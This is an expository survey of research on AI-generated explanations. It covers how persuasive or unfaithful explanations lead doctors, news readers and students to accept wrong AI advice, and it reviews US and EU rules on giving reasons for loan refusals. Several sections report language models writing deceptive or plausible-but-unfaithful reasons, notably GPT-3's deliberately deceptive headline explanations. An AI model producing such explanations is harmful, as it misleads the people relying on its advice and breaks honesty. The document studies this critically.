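The objection to writing explanations the way people expect is that it makes the explanations more persuasive and less true, though it seems a natural remedy when people misread accurate ones or can't use them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a reader wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. They regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem because, when the decision is wrong, a system that aims to convince is closer to lying than to making an innocent mistake.

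The fake-review study shows how this can happen. Its prompt listed the cues that people find meaningful before ChatGPT had read any reviews, and the follow-up prompt asked for something convincing. One of the six reviews was a garbled account of an e-book, and it kept repeating that the characters were in a bar. The written explanation cited the repetition and some contradictions, which were good reasons to think the review was fake. It also cited the failure to discuss the Kindle's screen or battery life, although the shopper in the scenario was choosing a book. Two of its four reasons were wrong about the review, regardless of what had produced the label.

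According to another text, a toy review contradicted itself because the writer had bought the toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son, though a parent could easily have done both.

Naveed and colleagues reply that a faithful explanation can also do harm if it gives people a false sense of understanding. They want explanations to make the system's decision procedure clear and open to checking, and to connect the decision with evidence that people can assess for themselves. They admit that their own study did not measure faithfulness, and they warn about persuasive explanations that have little substance.

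Their case is strongest where only the presentation changes. When Schuff and colleagues showed the same attribution as bar charts instead of coloured words, the effect of word length disappeared. They also adjusted the shades to allow for drift in people's ratings over time. The adjusted colours depart from the original numbers, but they brought readers' ratings closer to those numbers. Similarly, a lender could tell the refused applicant that the 0.20 for a 48-month term is a comparison with applicants in general, not with a 36-month loan. All of these changes allow for readers' expectations without making the explanation less true.

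The objection is right when readers' expectations determine which reasons appear in an explanation. If a prompt asks for contradictions and a salesy tone, the explanation will tend to cite them, even if the classifier relied on something else. The small language models that explained loan refusals similarly presented favourable features as reasons for refusal.

How much this matters depends on what the reader needs to know. A shopper mainly wants to know whether to believe the review of the gloves, and the contradiction is a good reason not to, even if it played no part in the classifier's decision. A refused loan applicant needs the lender's actual reason, because a different one, however sensible, could lead them to change the wrong thing. Even for the shopper, the study should have replaced the heading "Why we marked this review as Fake", which would be fair only if removing the contradiction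 from the review noticeably changed the classifier's score.

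## Persuasive text beside wrong advice: chest X-rays and news headlines

A shopper who gets an invented reason for a correct label still avoids the fake review. But when the label is also wrong, the explanation may be the reader's best chance of noticing the error. Designers hope that sound reasons will reassure people about good advice and that strange ones will make them question bad advice. But a language model can write plausible reasons for bad advice too, and readers may then accept it along with the good.

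### Eighty X-rays, with and without reasons

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. Each image came with patient details and one finding suggested by an AI system, such as pneumonia. Participants marked the finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". All were trained to read chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist, because the researchers wanted people who knew enough to disagree with the AI but might still need its help. The researchers doubled the pay of the top-performing fifth to keep participants trying for the full hour.

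Each participant saw 20 images in each of four conditions: the classifier's suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, and with both. A heatmap colours the areas of the image that most influenced the classifier. Participants thought they were working with four different AI systems, but one classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier was right 70 per cent of the time in every condition.

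The heatmaps were computed from the classifier itself. An added language component wrote the text. It received the image data and the classifier's suggestion, and it had been trained on sentences from real radiology reports. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that such training can make a text plausible without making it faithful.

### Good and poor explanations of right and wrong advice

Three experienced radiologists had judged 160 of the suggestions beforehand, and their majority vote decided which were right. They also rated the factual correctness of each heatmap, each text and each combination of the two from 1 to 7. They rated how correctly the explanation accounted for the finding in that image if the suggestion was right, or how correctly it pointed out features that would be relevant to the finding if the suggestion was wrong. A text accompanying a wrong suggestion of pneumonia could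 therefore score well if it described a real shadow that might have indicated pneumonia.

The researchers averaged the three ratings and selected 80 cases, excluding any that one radiologist had called "not present" and another "definitely present". Agreement among the radiologists was still only moderate, with kappa scores of 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the "wrong" advice was debatable.

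The radiologists compared each explanation with the X-ray and knew nothing about how the classifier had reached its suggestion, so their scores measured factual correctness rather than faithfulness to the model. Suppose a classifier suggests pneumonia because of a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its images. A text that describes a real shadow in the left lung would get a high score, although the shadow had nothing to do with the suggestion. A heatmap that coloured the label would get the lowest score, even though it showed the actual reason for the suggestion. The heatmap would also be more useful, because a doctor who saw it would stop trusting the suggestion.

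Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into good and poor at the median score, which gives four combinations:

| Advice | Explanation | Name in the study | Likely effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | Convincing | Accepts good advice |
| Right | Poor | Confusing | Doubts good advice |
| Wrong | Good | Misleading | Accepts bad advice |
| Wrong | Poor | Revealing | Notices the mistake |

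### How far the text misled clinicians

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, people who had only the text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both text and heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with only the heatmap. The effect was strongest for misleading explanations. A factually good text made people 10.1 points more likely to accept a wrong suggestion than no explanation did.

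The same willingness to agree helped readers when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, because the poor explanation didn't put them off. In these cases, accuracy with text alone was 6.6 points higher than with heatmaps alone and 5.7 points higher than with text and heatmaps together. Overall, readers agreed with the AI 67.3 per cent of the time when its advice came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions.

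Wrong advice made up 30 per cent of the cases, so the loss of 7.3 points on those cases lowered overall accuracy by only about 2 points. A gain of about 3 points on the cases with right advice offset that drop, so a hospital that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the text did no harm.

Whether persuasive text does harm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The AI in this study always suggested that something was present, so all its errors were false alarms. Accepting a false alarm might lead to unnecessary treatment, but rejecting a correct suggestion might leave pneumonia untreated, and text explanations made such rejections less likely. The study doesn't show what happens when an AI misses a disease and explains why the lungs look clear. In Bono's trial with security analysts, false reassurance did far more damage than false alarms.

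Kayser and colleagues call the over-reliance "severe", which seems too strong for a difference of 3.5 points in agreement. The statistical evidence is also moderate. Most of these comparisons were significant at the 5 per cent level, but some were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They single out the benefit of showing text and heatmap together as a result that survived the correction.

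### What a heatmap adds

That benefit appeared when the quality of the explanation matched the advice, meaning that a good explanation came with right advice or a poor one with wrong advice. The paper gives the accuracy with text in these cases as 76.5 per cent, and the other accuracies in this table follow from the differences it reports:

| Condition | Accuracy when quality matched advice (per cent) | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Seconds per case |
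|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 77.3 | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Heatmap | 79.1 | 3.11 | 39.6 |
| Text | 76.5 | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Text and heatmap | 83.6 | 2.05 | 43.1 |

Adding a heatmap to the text raised accuracy by 7.1 points and took almost no extra time. The gain over no explanation was 6.3 points, although another sentence in the paper gives 4.3.

What people preferred was a poor guide to these results. They ranked text alone first and heatmaps last, and they also rated text the most useful on individual cases. They guessed that the system with heatmaps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

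Heatmaps may help because their faults are easier to see. A doctor can tell at a glance that a patch of colour over the shoulder isn't evidence of pneumonia, whereas a sentence about a shadow at the base of the left lung sounds equally competent whether or not the shadow is there. When participants correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated heatmaps as more useful the lower the radiologists had scored them. Ratings of text, alone or with a heatmap, showed no such pattern.

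But heatmaps also made people respond to an explanation's quality when it pointed to the wrong answer. With misleading and confusing explanations, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with a heatmap than with no explanation, and 3.9 points lower with both heatmap and text, though the second difference was just short of significance.

A heatmap therefore helps only if bad advice usually comes with a bad heatmap. In this study, wrong suggestions tended to have worse explanations, but the researchers picked cases to cover the full range of scores, so the sample doesn't show how often bad advice and bad heatmaps would occur together in a hospital. An operator would have to measure this on its own system before relying on heatmaps as a warning.

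### Reasons for believing false headlines

The clinicians could look for the shadow on the X-ray, but most people who read a surprising headline have nothing comparable to check. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 American adults judged statements with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. About half the participants judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw the AI's verdict, and could then change the rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it.

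GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT, wrote the explanations by completing both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for each statement, which produced one honest and one deceptive explanation. The researchers had chosen the verdict in advance, so the explanations were arguments for it, not descriptions of how any classifier had reached it.

One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organization had announced no such event. The deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with a stop in Raleigh. The Raleigh detail makes the claim sound researched, but the headline would be false even if the bus tour were real.

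These are the changes in belief on the five-point scale after a wrong verdict:

| Headline | Wrong verdict alone | Added by the deceptive explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 | +1.03 |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 | −2.44 |

Belief in true headlines may have fallen less than it appears. The regression has separate terms for the difference between an effect on true headlines and the same effect on false ones. If the published coefficients are those terms, the wrong verdict lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.40. On either reading, the explanation lowered belief further, but the verdict alone accounted for most of the fall.

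The paper's title rests on a different comparison, between deceptive and honest explanations. Deceptive ones changed people's ratings more, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may benefit from being novel and stirring up emotion. The limits of the rating scale could also explain the difference. Someone who first rated a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If most people's initial ratings leaned toward the correct answer, deceptive explanations would produce larger changes even without being more convincing.

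### Whether readers discounted bad arguments

The researchers also classed each explanation as logically valid or invalid, where valid means that the verdict would follow if the stated reason were true. The bus tour explanation was invalid. For a true headline about President Biden visiting American troops in Poland, the deceptive explanation was that Biden "has never visited troops in Poland". That explanation is false but valid, because the headline would be false if Biden had never visited troops there.

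Readers' belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid, a difference about as large as the effect of adding an explanation. (One sentence in the preprint describes this as an increase, but the coefficient is negative and the section heading describes a decrease.) For true headlines, the researchers found no significant difference.

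This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The experiment used 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each, so the researchers could not compare a valid and an invalid defence of the same headline. Readers may have rejected some invalid explanations because the story was very unlikely rather than because the logic was bad. For example, one explanation defended a report that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce by quoting an unrelated remark about Hillary Clinton's election campaign. The analysis also treated all ratings as independent, although each person gave 20, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

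Careful reading is enough to spot an invalid argument, but the explanation about Poland was valid and had a false premise, which readers could catch only if they knew the facts or looked them up. Danry and colleagues found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference. Participants rated their own knowledge, so the ratings may partly measure overconfidence.

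With trivia, deceptive explanations did not significantly add to the effect of a wrong verdict. The researchers suspect that people care less about trivia and so accept the verdict without needing a reason. The materials may also have contributed. In one example, the "honest" explanation stated that an aircraft's black box is painted matte black, and the "deceptive" one stated that it is bright orange, which is correct. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the version published the following year, bases its main figures on the 589 people who judged headlines.

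### Persuasive wording and plain wording

If persuasive writing causes over-reliance, a plainer style should reduce it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether that person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. One group got no explanation, and the other three read one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each answer, all participants learned whether they had been right.

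No style of explanation significantly changed accuracy. Compared with showing the prediction alone, neutral explanations produced the clearest increase in how often people followed the AI. The increase was weaker with mild persuasion and seemed to fade with extreme persuasion, perhaps because the exaggeration put readers off. People also took much longer to answer after reading the extreme versions.

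Greater agreement with the AI didn't bring more correct answers, as it normally would with a fairly accurate AI, because people also followed its wrong predictions more often. Marusich and colleagues report that agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones, although they had not planned this analysis in advance. Of the 160 people who saw no explanation or a neutral one, 49 did better than the AI, compared with 37 of the 160 who saw a persuasive one, but the difference was not significant.

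These results make it less likely that a lender or a hospital could solve the problem by removing persuasive phrases. The neutral texts still gave a reason for every prediction, and a reason alone may be enough to persuade readers. iStart's trade article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes another study with a similar outcome. Recommendations without reasons improved evaluators' decisions, while narrative explanations increased compliance without that improvement.

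Explanations don't always measurably increase agreement with wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which could easily be chance. This result is better than the others, since the explanations helped people more with right advice than they hurt them with wrong advice. But the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, and even without explanations, people failed to override 60 per cent of the wrong advice.

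### Checking the reasons against the evidence

The best evidence that text can help people catch mistakes comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave students two kinds of problem: grids of shapes with a missing panel to choose, and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Each student had ten problems, and the AI's answer was right for six of them. The researchers measured how often students gave the AI's answer when it was right, and how often students gave the correct answer when the AI was wrong ("error recovery").

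| Problem | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right (per cent) | Recovered when AI was wrong (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Explanation by a language model | 84.2 | 16.2 |
| Shapes | Probability of each answer | 75.8 | 37.5 |
| Logic | Nothing | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| Logic | Explanation by a language model | 89.2 | 47.5 |
| Logic | Explanation by an expert | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| Logic | Probability of each answer | 55.0 | 35.0 |

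For the shapes, text looks much worse than probabilities. Each group had 20 students with four wrong answers each, so the percentages correspond to 13 recoveries out of 80 with text and 30 out of 80 with probabilities. The revised version of the paper reports no significant difference in recovery across the groups (p = 0.055), but the sample is too small and the p-value too close to the threshold to show that the displays work equally well.

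The comparison has other weaknesses. The two groups used different AI systems, since the text came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialized puzzle-solving network. Recovery also requires solving the puzzle, and students without help solved only 24.6 per cent. Some students who received AI advice may have realized it was wrong and then picked another wrong panel.

In a separate experiment with the shapes, 27 students answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.67 per cent of the time both before and after the explanation. The explanations still raised their average confidence over all the puzzles from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

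On the logic questions, the language model's explanations scored best on every measure. Students who read them got 72.5 per cent of the answers right, compared with 60 per cent for the AI itself and 48.5 per cent for students who saw only its answer. The accuracy gain is large enough to be convincing. The evidence on recovery is weaker, because the paper prints identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, and one set is probably a copying error.

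Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal problems better than visual ones. A related reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the passage and find any that doesn't follow. Someone judging a headline can check the explanation's logic but not its facts. Someone predicting a stranger's income has facts to check, but can't tell whether they settle the question, because people with the same education and job earn different amounts. This would explain why text helped with the LSAT and not with the other two, but nobody has tested it directly. The AI models also differed between the two sets of problems, and even on the LSAT the students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

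Refused loan applicants are worse off than any of these readers, because they can't check what a feature did to their score.

### Expertise

In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked a senior endocrinologist to judge patients' risk of type 2 diabetes from their two most recent clinical notes. The endocrinologist then read a language model's prediction and explanation and judged the same patients again. The explanations did not change any of the endocrinologist's judgments.

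In one of the four published cases, the model predicted a high risk for a 40-year-old who did not go on to develop diabetes. Its explanation listed a raised glucose level under the heading "Hypertriglyceridemia" (too much fat in the blood). The endocrinologist noticed the error and still judged the risk to be low. In another case, the model predicted a low risk for a man with a body mass index of 55.7. Like the weakened scam warnings, its explanation included the crucial evidence but played it down, describing him as "severely obese, but not significantly higher than his previous measurement". The endocrinologist replied that severe obesity should have counted for more, and the man was later diagnosed with diabetes.

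Chaturvedi and colleagues take the unchanged judgements as a sign that the explanations "do not exert undue persuasive influence". One specialist and a handful of cases can't support that conclusion. An expert who never changes their mind will also ignore good advice, although these cases don't show whether that happened. In a third case, the endocrinologist and the model both predicted a high risk for a patient who was not diagnosed, so their agreement didn't guarantee a correct prediction.

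The endocrinologist had also settled on an answer before seeing the model's. Deciding first may have helped, but it isn't enough by itself, because the people who judged headlines did the same and still changed their ratings. Confidence in the first answer also seems to matter. In the experiment with 27 students, each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. But confidence made the students resist correct answers too, so it protects people only when their first answer is right.

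Expertise may help people judge how far to trust their own answers, even when it doesn't improve those answers. DHInsights, a digital health publication, reports on a study in which language-model explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone. But the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, so they had a clearer idea of when to be cautious and, for example, order another test or ask a colleague. The article expresses more concern about the study's lay participants, since many patients now ask chatbots for medical advice.

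### A second form of display

The heatmaps in the X-ray study helped because they gave clinicians another way to judge the advice, and they often looked wrong when the advice was wrong. More detail doesn't always help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also tested advice broken down by type of input, and people who saw the breakdown overrode wrong advice less often than those who saw a single recommendation.

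Probabilities can serve as a second display if they fall when the AI is likely to be wrong. For the shape puzzles, the network often spread its probabilities over several panels, which gave students a reason to doubt its first choice. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a wrong answer a very high probability. Students who saw these probabilities got 47.0 per cent of the questions right, slightly fewer than students who saw only the answer.

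Even when the probabilities were informative, the students did not make full use of them. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the shape-puzzle results, accepting the AI's answer if its probability was well ahead of the next one and otherwise keeping the student's. The rule would have been right 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the students. The researchers devised it after the experiment and tested it on the same data, so it may do less well on new puzzles. When the AI was wrong, the rule would have given the right answer slightly less often than the students did, 31.2 per cent of the time against 37.5. Its advantage came from accepting 95 per cent of the AI's correct answers, many of which the students had rejected.

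## Refusal notices and the legal right to an explanation

The doctors and headline readers in the last section saw reasons only because a researcher chose to show them, but applicants refused a loan in the United States or the European Union have a legal right to reasons. The rules differ on whether the reasons must be true of the model, whether applicants must be able to understand them, and who checks compliance.

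### The American duty to give principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also requires them to give specific written reasons for any "adverse action", which includes refusing a loan, closing an account and declining to raise a credit limit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must state the "principal reason(s)" and can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

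*Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, sets out the purposes of this duty. Lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake. A notice may contain only two short phrases, which may be too short to serve these purposes.

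The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so they must be faithful to the model. The lender must name a factor, such as "age of automobile" in the official commentary, even if its connection with repayment would puzzle the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB's notes on the sample forms give the example of writing "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

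A lawful notice can therefore omit whether a factor raised or lowered the estimated risk. Most readers will guess correctly, but they could go wrong with a model like the German one, in which having no savings lowered the estimated risk. Someone refused partly because they had savings might read "savings record" and decide to save more.

Some applicants who are refused credit get no reasons at first. The CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) is a refusal letter telling applicants that they have 60 days to ask for the reasons. The lender then has 30 days to answer.

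If the lender used a credit score based on a consumer report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance and usually no more than four. These factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision, so the lender must still give the reasons for the refusal itself under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

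### From contributions to reason codes

A reason code stands for a fixed phrase. A lender that uses SHAP can calculate each feature's contribution to the predicted risk, discard the features that lowered it, sort the rest by the size of their contributions and look up the phrases for the first few. For the refused applicant introduced at the start, this gives the 48-month term (+0.20) and the low checking balance (+0.10).

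The official sample form lists 23 ready-made reasons and one open-ended option, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). None of the 23 concerns the length of the loan or the balance of a checking account, so this lender would have to word those reasons itself.

It would also have to decide what to compare the applicant with. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with all applicants, or compared with those who only just passed. SHAP values average out to about zero over all applicants, so the first method puts the term first. Suppose, however, that people whom the lender only just approved had also mostly asked for long loans:

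| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those just approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| Checking balance | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Savings record | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Score, including the base of 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.48 | +0.07 |

The second method ranks the checking balance first by a wide margin. A lender that gave only one reason would name the loan term under the first method and the checking balance under the second, and both reasons would be true of the model.

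Grouping inputs can also change which reason comes first. Suppose a larger model has three separate inputs about the checking account, each adding 0.04, and one about recent credit inquiries, adding 0.06. The inquiries come first if the lender ranks each input separately, but the checking account comes first if the lender adds related inputs together.

### What the refused applicant would read

Under the first method, the notice might give two reasons, "Length of loan requested" and "Checking account balance." Both are accurate, but they leave out most of what the lender knows.

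The notice doesn't show that the term counted for twice as much as the balance. Someone whose term added 0.16 and whose balance added 0.14 would get the same two phrases. The notice also omits the lack of a savings record, which counted in the applicant's favour.

Losing the joint effect of the term and the balance is more serious. The average score would be 0.30 if only the term varied as it does among other applicants, and 0.40 if only the balance did. Both averages are below the limit of 0.50, so fixing either problem would probably be enough, but an applicant who reads two reasons may well think both need fixing.

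Regulation B also doesn't require the lender to include the score or the limit with its reasons. The applicant missed approval by 0.05 and might have been approved for a slightly shorter loan, but would have received the same notice with a score of 0.90.

### What the regulator added, and what remains

The CFPB has issued two circulars about lenders whose models are hard to interpret. In the 2022 circular, it concluded that a lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender cannot defend itself by saying that it doesn't understand its own model. A footnote covers methods that explain a model after the fact, as SHAP does. These methods only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which the CFPB warned "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

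The footnote doesn't specify how to validate explanations, and Shanklin and colleagues proved that the accepted tests can disagree. Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason, but a factor that matters only in combination with another may or may not count as one, depending on what "principal" means.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) says that a lender breaks the law if it ticks the closest reason on a checklist when the real reason is not listed. If a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable, even if the lender thought that profession was a guide to income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give details, such as the type of shop, instead of writing "purchasing history".

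By the same reasoning, the lender could not tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" for a refusal based on the 48-month term. An applicant who believed that reason might wait for a pay rise instead of asking for a shorter loan.

Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular conflicted with the law and created uncertainty. This objection is weak against the rule on the closest phrase, because that rule comes from Regulation B itself. It is stronger against the shopping example, because a lender that doesn't have to explain how a factor counted could reasonably wonder how much detail it must give about that factor.

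The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" in the Federal Register (2025) and gave general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) points out that the statute, Regulation B and its official commentary did not change. Lenders must therefore still give accurate and specific reasons, and may not tick the closest phrase on a form. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's published position on validating explanation methods and its examples about professions and shopping.

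The CFPB's final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which took effect on 21 July 2026, amends other parts of Regulation B, covering disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Two organizations sued over these changes on 29 October, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

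The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact, which is when a practice looks neutral but harms a protected group. This change may make refusal notices less useful. If a notice truthfully names a factor that has this effect, the applicant will find it harder to use that factor against the lender.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

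The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, identified as CK in court papers, a contract for ten euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

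The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then declined to act, saying the company had done enough. CK appealed, and the Administrative Court of Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to hand over.

The Court ruled in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to *The Hollow Explanation*, a blog essay (SmarterArticles, 2026), the Court held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise, easy to understand, and sufficient for her to challenge the decision.

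Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even in the refused loan example, with only three features, the SHAP formula and the table of eight expected scores contain everything needed to work out the 0.20 for the term, but few applicants could use them to find something to dispute.

The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the refused applicant, this might mean reporting whether the lender would have approved a 36-month loan. An American notice doesn't have to include this information, which is easier to verify than a "principal reason" because anyone with access to the classifier can change the loan term and run it again. But the company still chooses which change to report, as the operator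 of the bail classifier could.

A company can't refuse to explain a decision just because it calls its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the company that built the classifier as well as the lender that sent the refusal.

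### Newer European rights

Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, also gives loan applicants a right to ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation if a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can then give their own view and have a person review the decision. The GDPR right is narrower because it covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

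Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a decision significantly harms someone and is based on the output of a system that the Act classes as high-risk. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues note that these high-risk systems include those used in credit scoring, education and employment, the areas they tested.

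Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But the article depends on the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules. So whether someone can rely on Article 86 yet depends on the amended timetable. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it will probably matter less to loan applicants than to people refused a job or university place after a human decision based on an AI score.

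### Who checks the reasons

| Rule | Must the reasons be true of the model? | Must people be able to understand them? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Yes, they must describe the factors actually scored | In part: they must be specific, but need not explain how or why a factor counted | Federal and state authorities, and courts |
| GDPR, as interpreted in CK's case | Yes, they must describe what the company actually applied | Yes, and well enough to challenge the decision | Data protection authorities and courts |
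| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Not in so many words, but they must cover the logic of the processing | Yes | A person at the lender, if the applicant asks for a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not in so many words, but they must cover the system's role | Yes | Market surveillance authorities, after a complaint |

None of these rules requires a company to test whether people understand its reasons. The experiments with templates and narratives are only indirect evidence about legal notices, but they suggest that a bare list of factors would leave readers wanting more information. Readers of the templates by Feldhus and colleagues asked for context, which Regulation B allows lenders to omit.

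The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) provides direct official evidence on accuracy. Examiners looked at car lenders whose credit models sometimes used more than a thousand variables, and found that the lenders had not validated that their methods of selecting reasons gave accurate results.

This shows only that the lenders hadn't adequately checked the reasons, which may have been correct. The CFPB gave no figure for inaccurate notices. The finding may concern a single company, because the CFPB wrote about lenders in the plural to protect their identity. Examiners told the lenders to test their methods. The lenders sent in reports, which the CFPB was still reviewing when it published its findings.

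The May 2025 withdrawal notice does not list these findings, but they only describe past examinations and impose no duty on other lenders. The CFPB also said in the notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what the law requires. Other federal agencies and the states can still act, and applicants can sue, but an applicant who can't see the model has little reason to suspect that a plausible stated reason is false.

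NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized a new AI framework from the OCC, the regulator of national banks, for not addressing loan refusals that lack a clear reason. The group had earlier called for a guaranteed explanation of every AI refusal and independent audits of lending models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already guarantees a statement of reasons. Audits would add more than a second guarantee, because an auditor could compare the stated reasons with the model.

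Colorado will instead let applicants check the data. From 1 January 2027, banks there must show applicants all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant could then find a clerical error even in a figure that was not among the stated reasons, but a list of a thousand inputs would not show which ones mattered to the decision.

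Even a fully accurate account of the model might not help someone challenge a decision. SmarterArticles describes work by three German researchers who argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong. SHAP, for example, divides up the 0.55 the same way whether or not 55 per cent of such applicants actually default.

### For and against standard wording

Standard phrases make refusals easier to compare. If every lender used "length of employment" in the same way, a regulator could count how often women and men were given that reason and compare lenders. That would be much harder with language models' narratives, which sometimes varied in tone or added disclaimers depending on the applicant's group.

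Short phrases also make enforcement easier. An examiner can compare the single claim in "length of loan requested" with the model, whereas a 250-word letter may contain 20 claims, including advice nobody has tested. And regulators can prohibit a misleading phrase in every lender's notices at once.

The main argument against a standard list of reasons is that models change faster than the list does. A lender using a model with a thousand inputs will often refuse people for reasons that aren't on the list, and ticking the closest phrase is easier than writing a new one. The same phrase then stands for different reasons at different lenders, so notices that look comparable are not. Lenders could avoid this problem by writing every unusual reason in the open-ended field, but that would lose much of the benefit of standard wording.

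Standard wording can be too broad even when it is accurate. Regulation B gives the example of a lender that considers only references from banks. The lender should write "insufficient bank references", because an applicant who reads the form's "insufficient credit references" could look for references that the lender would ignore.

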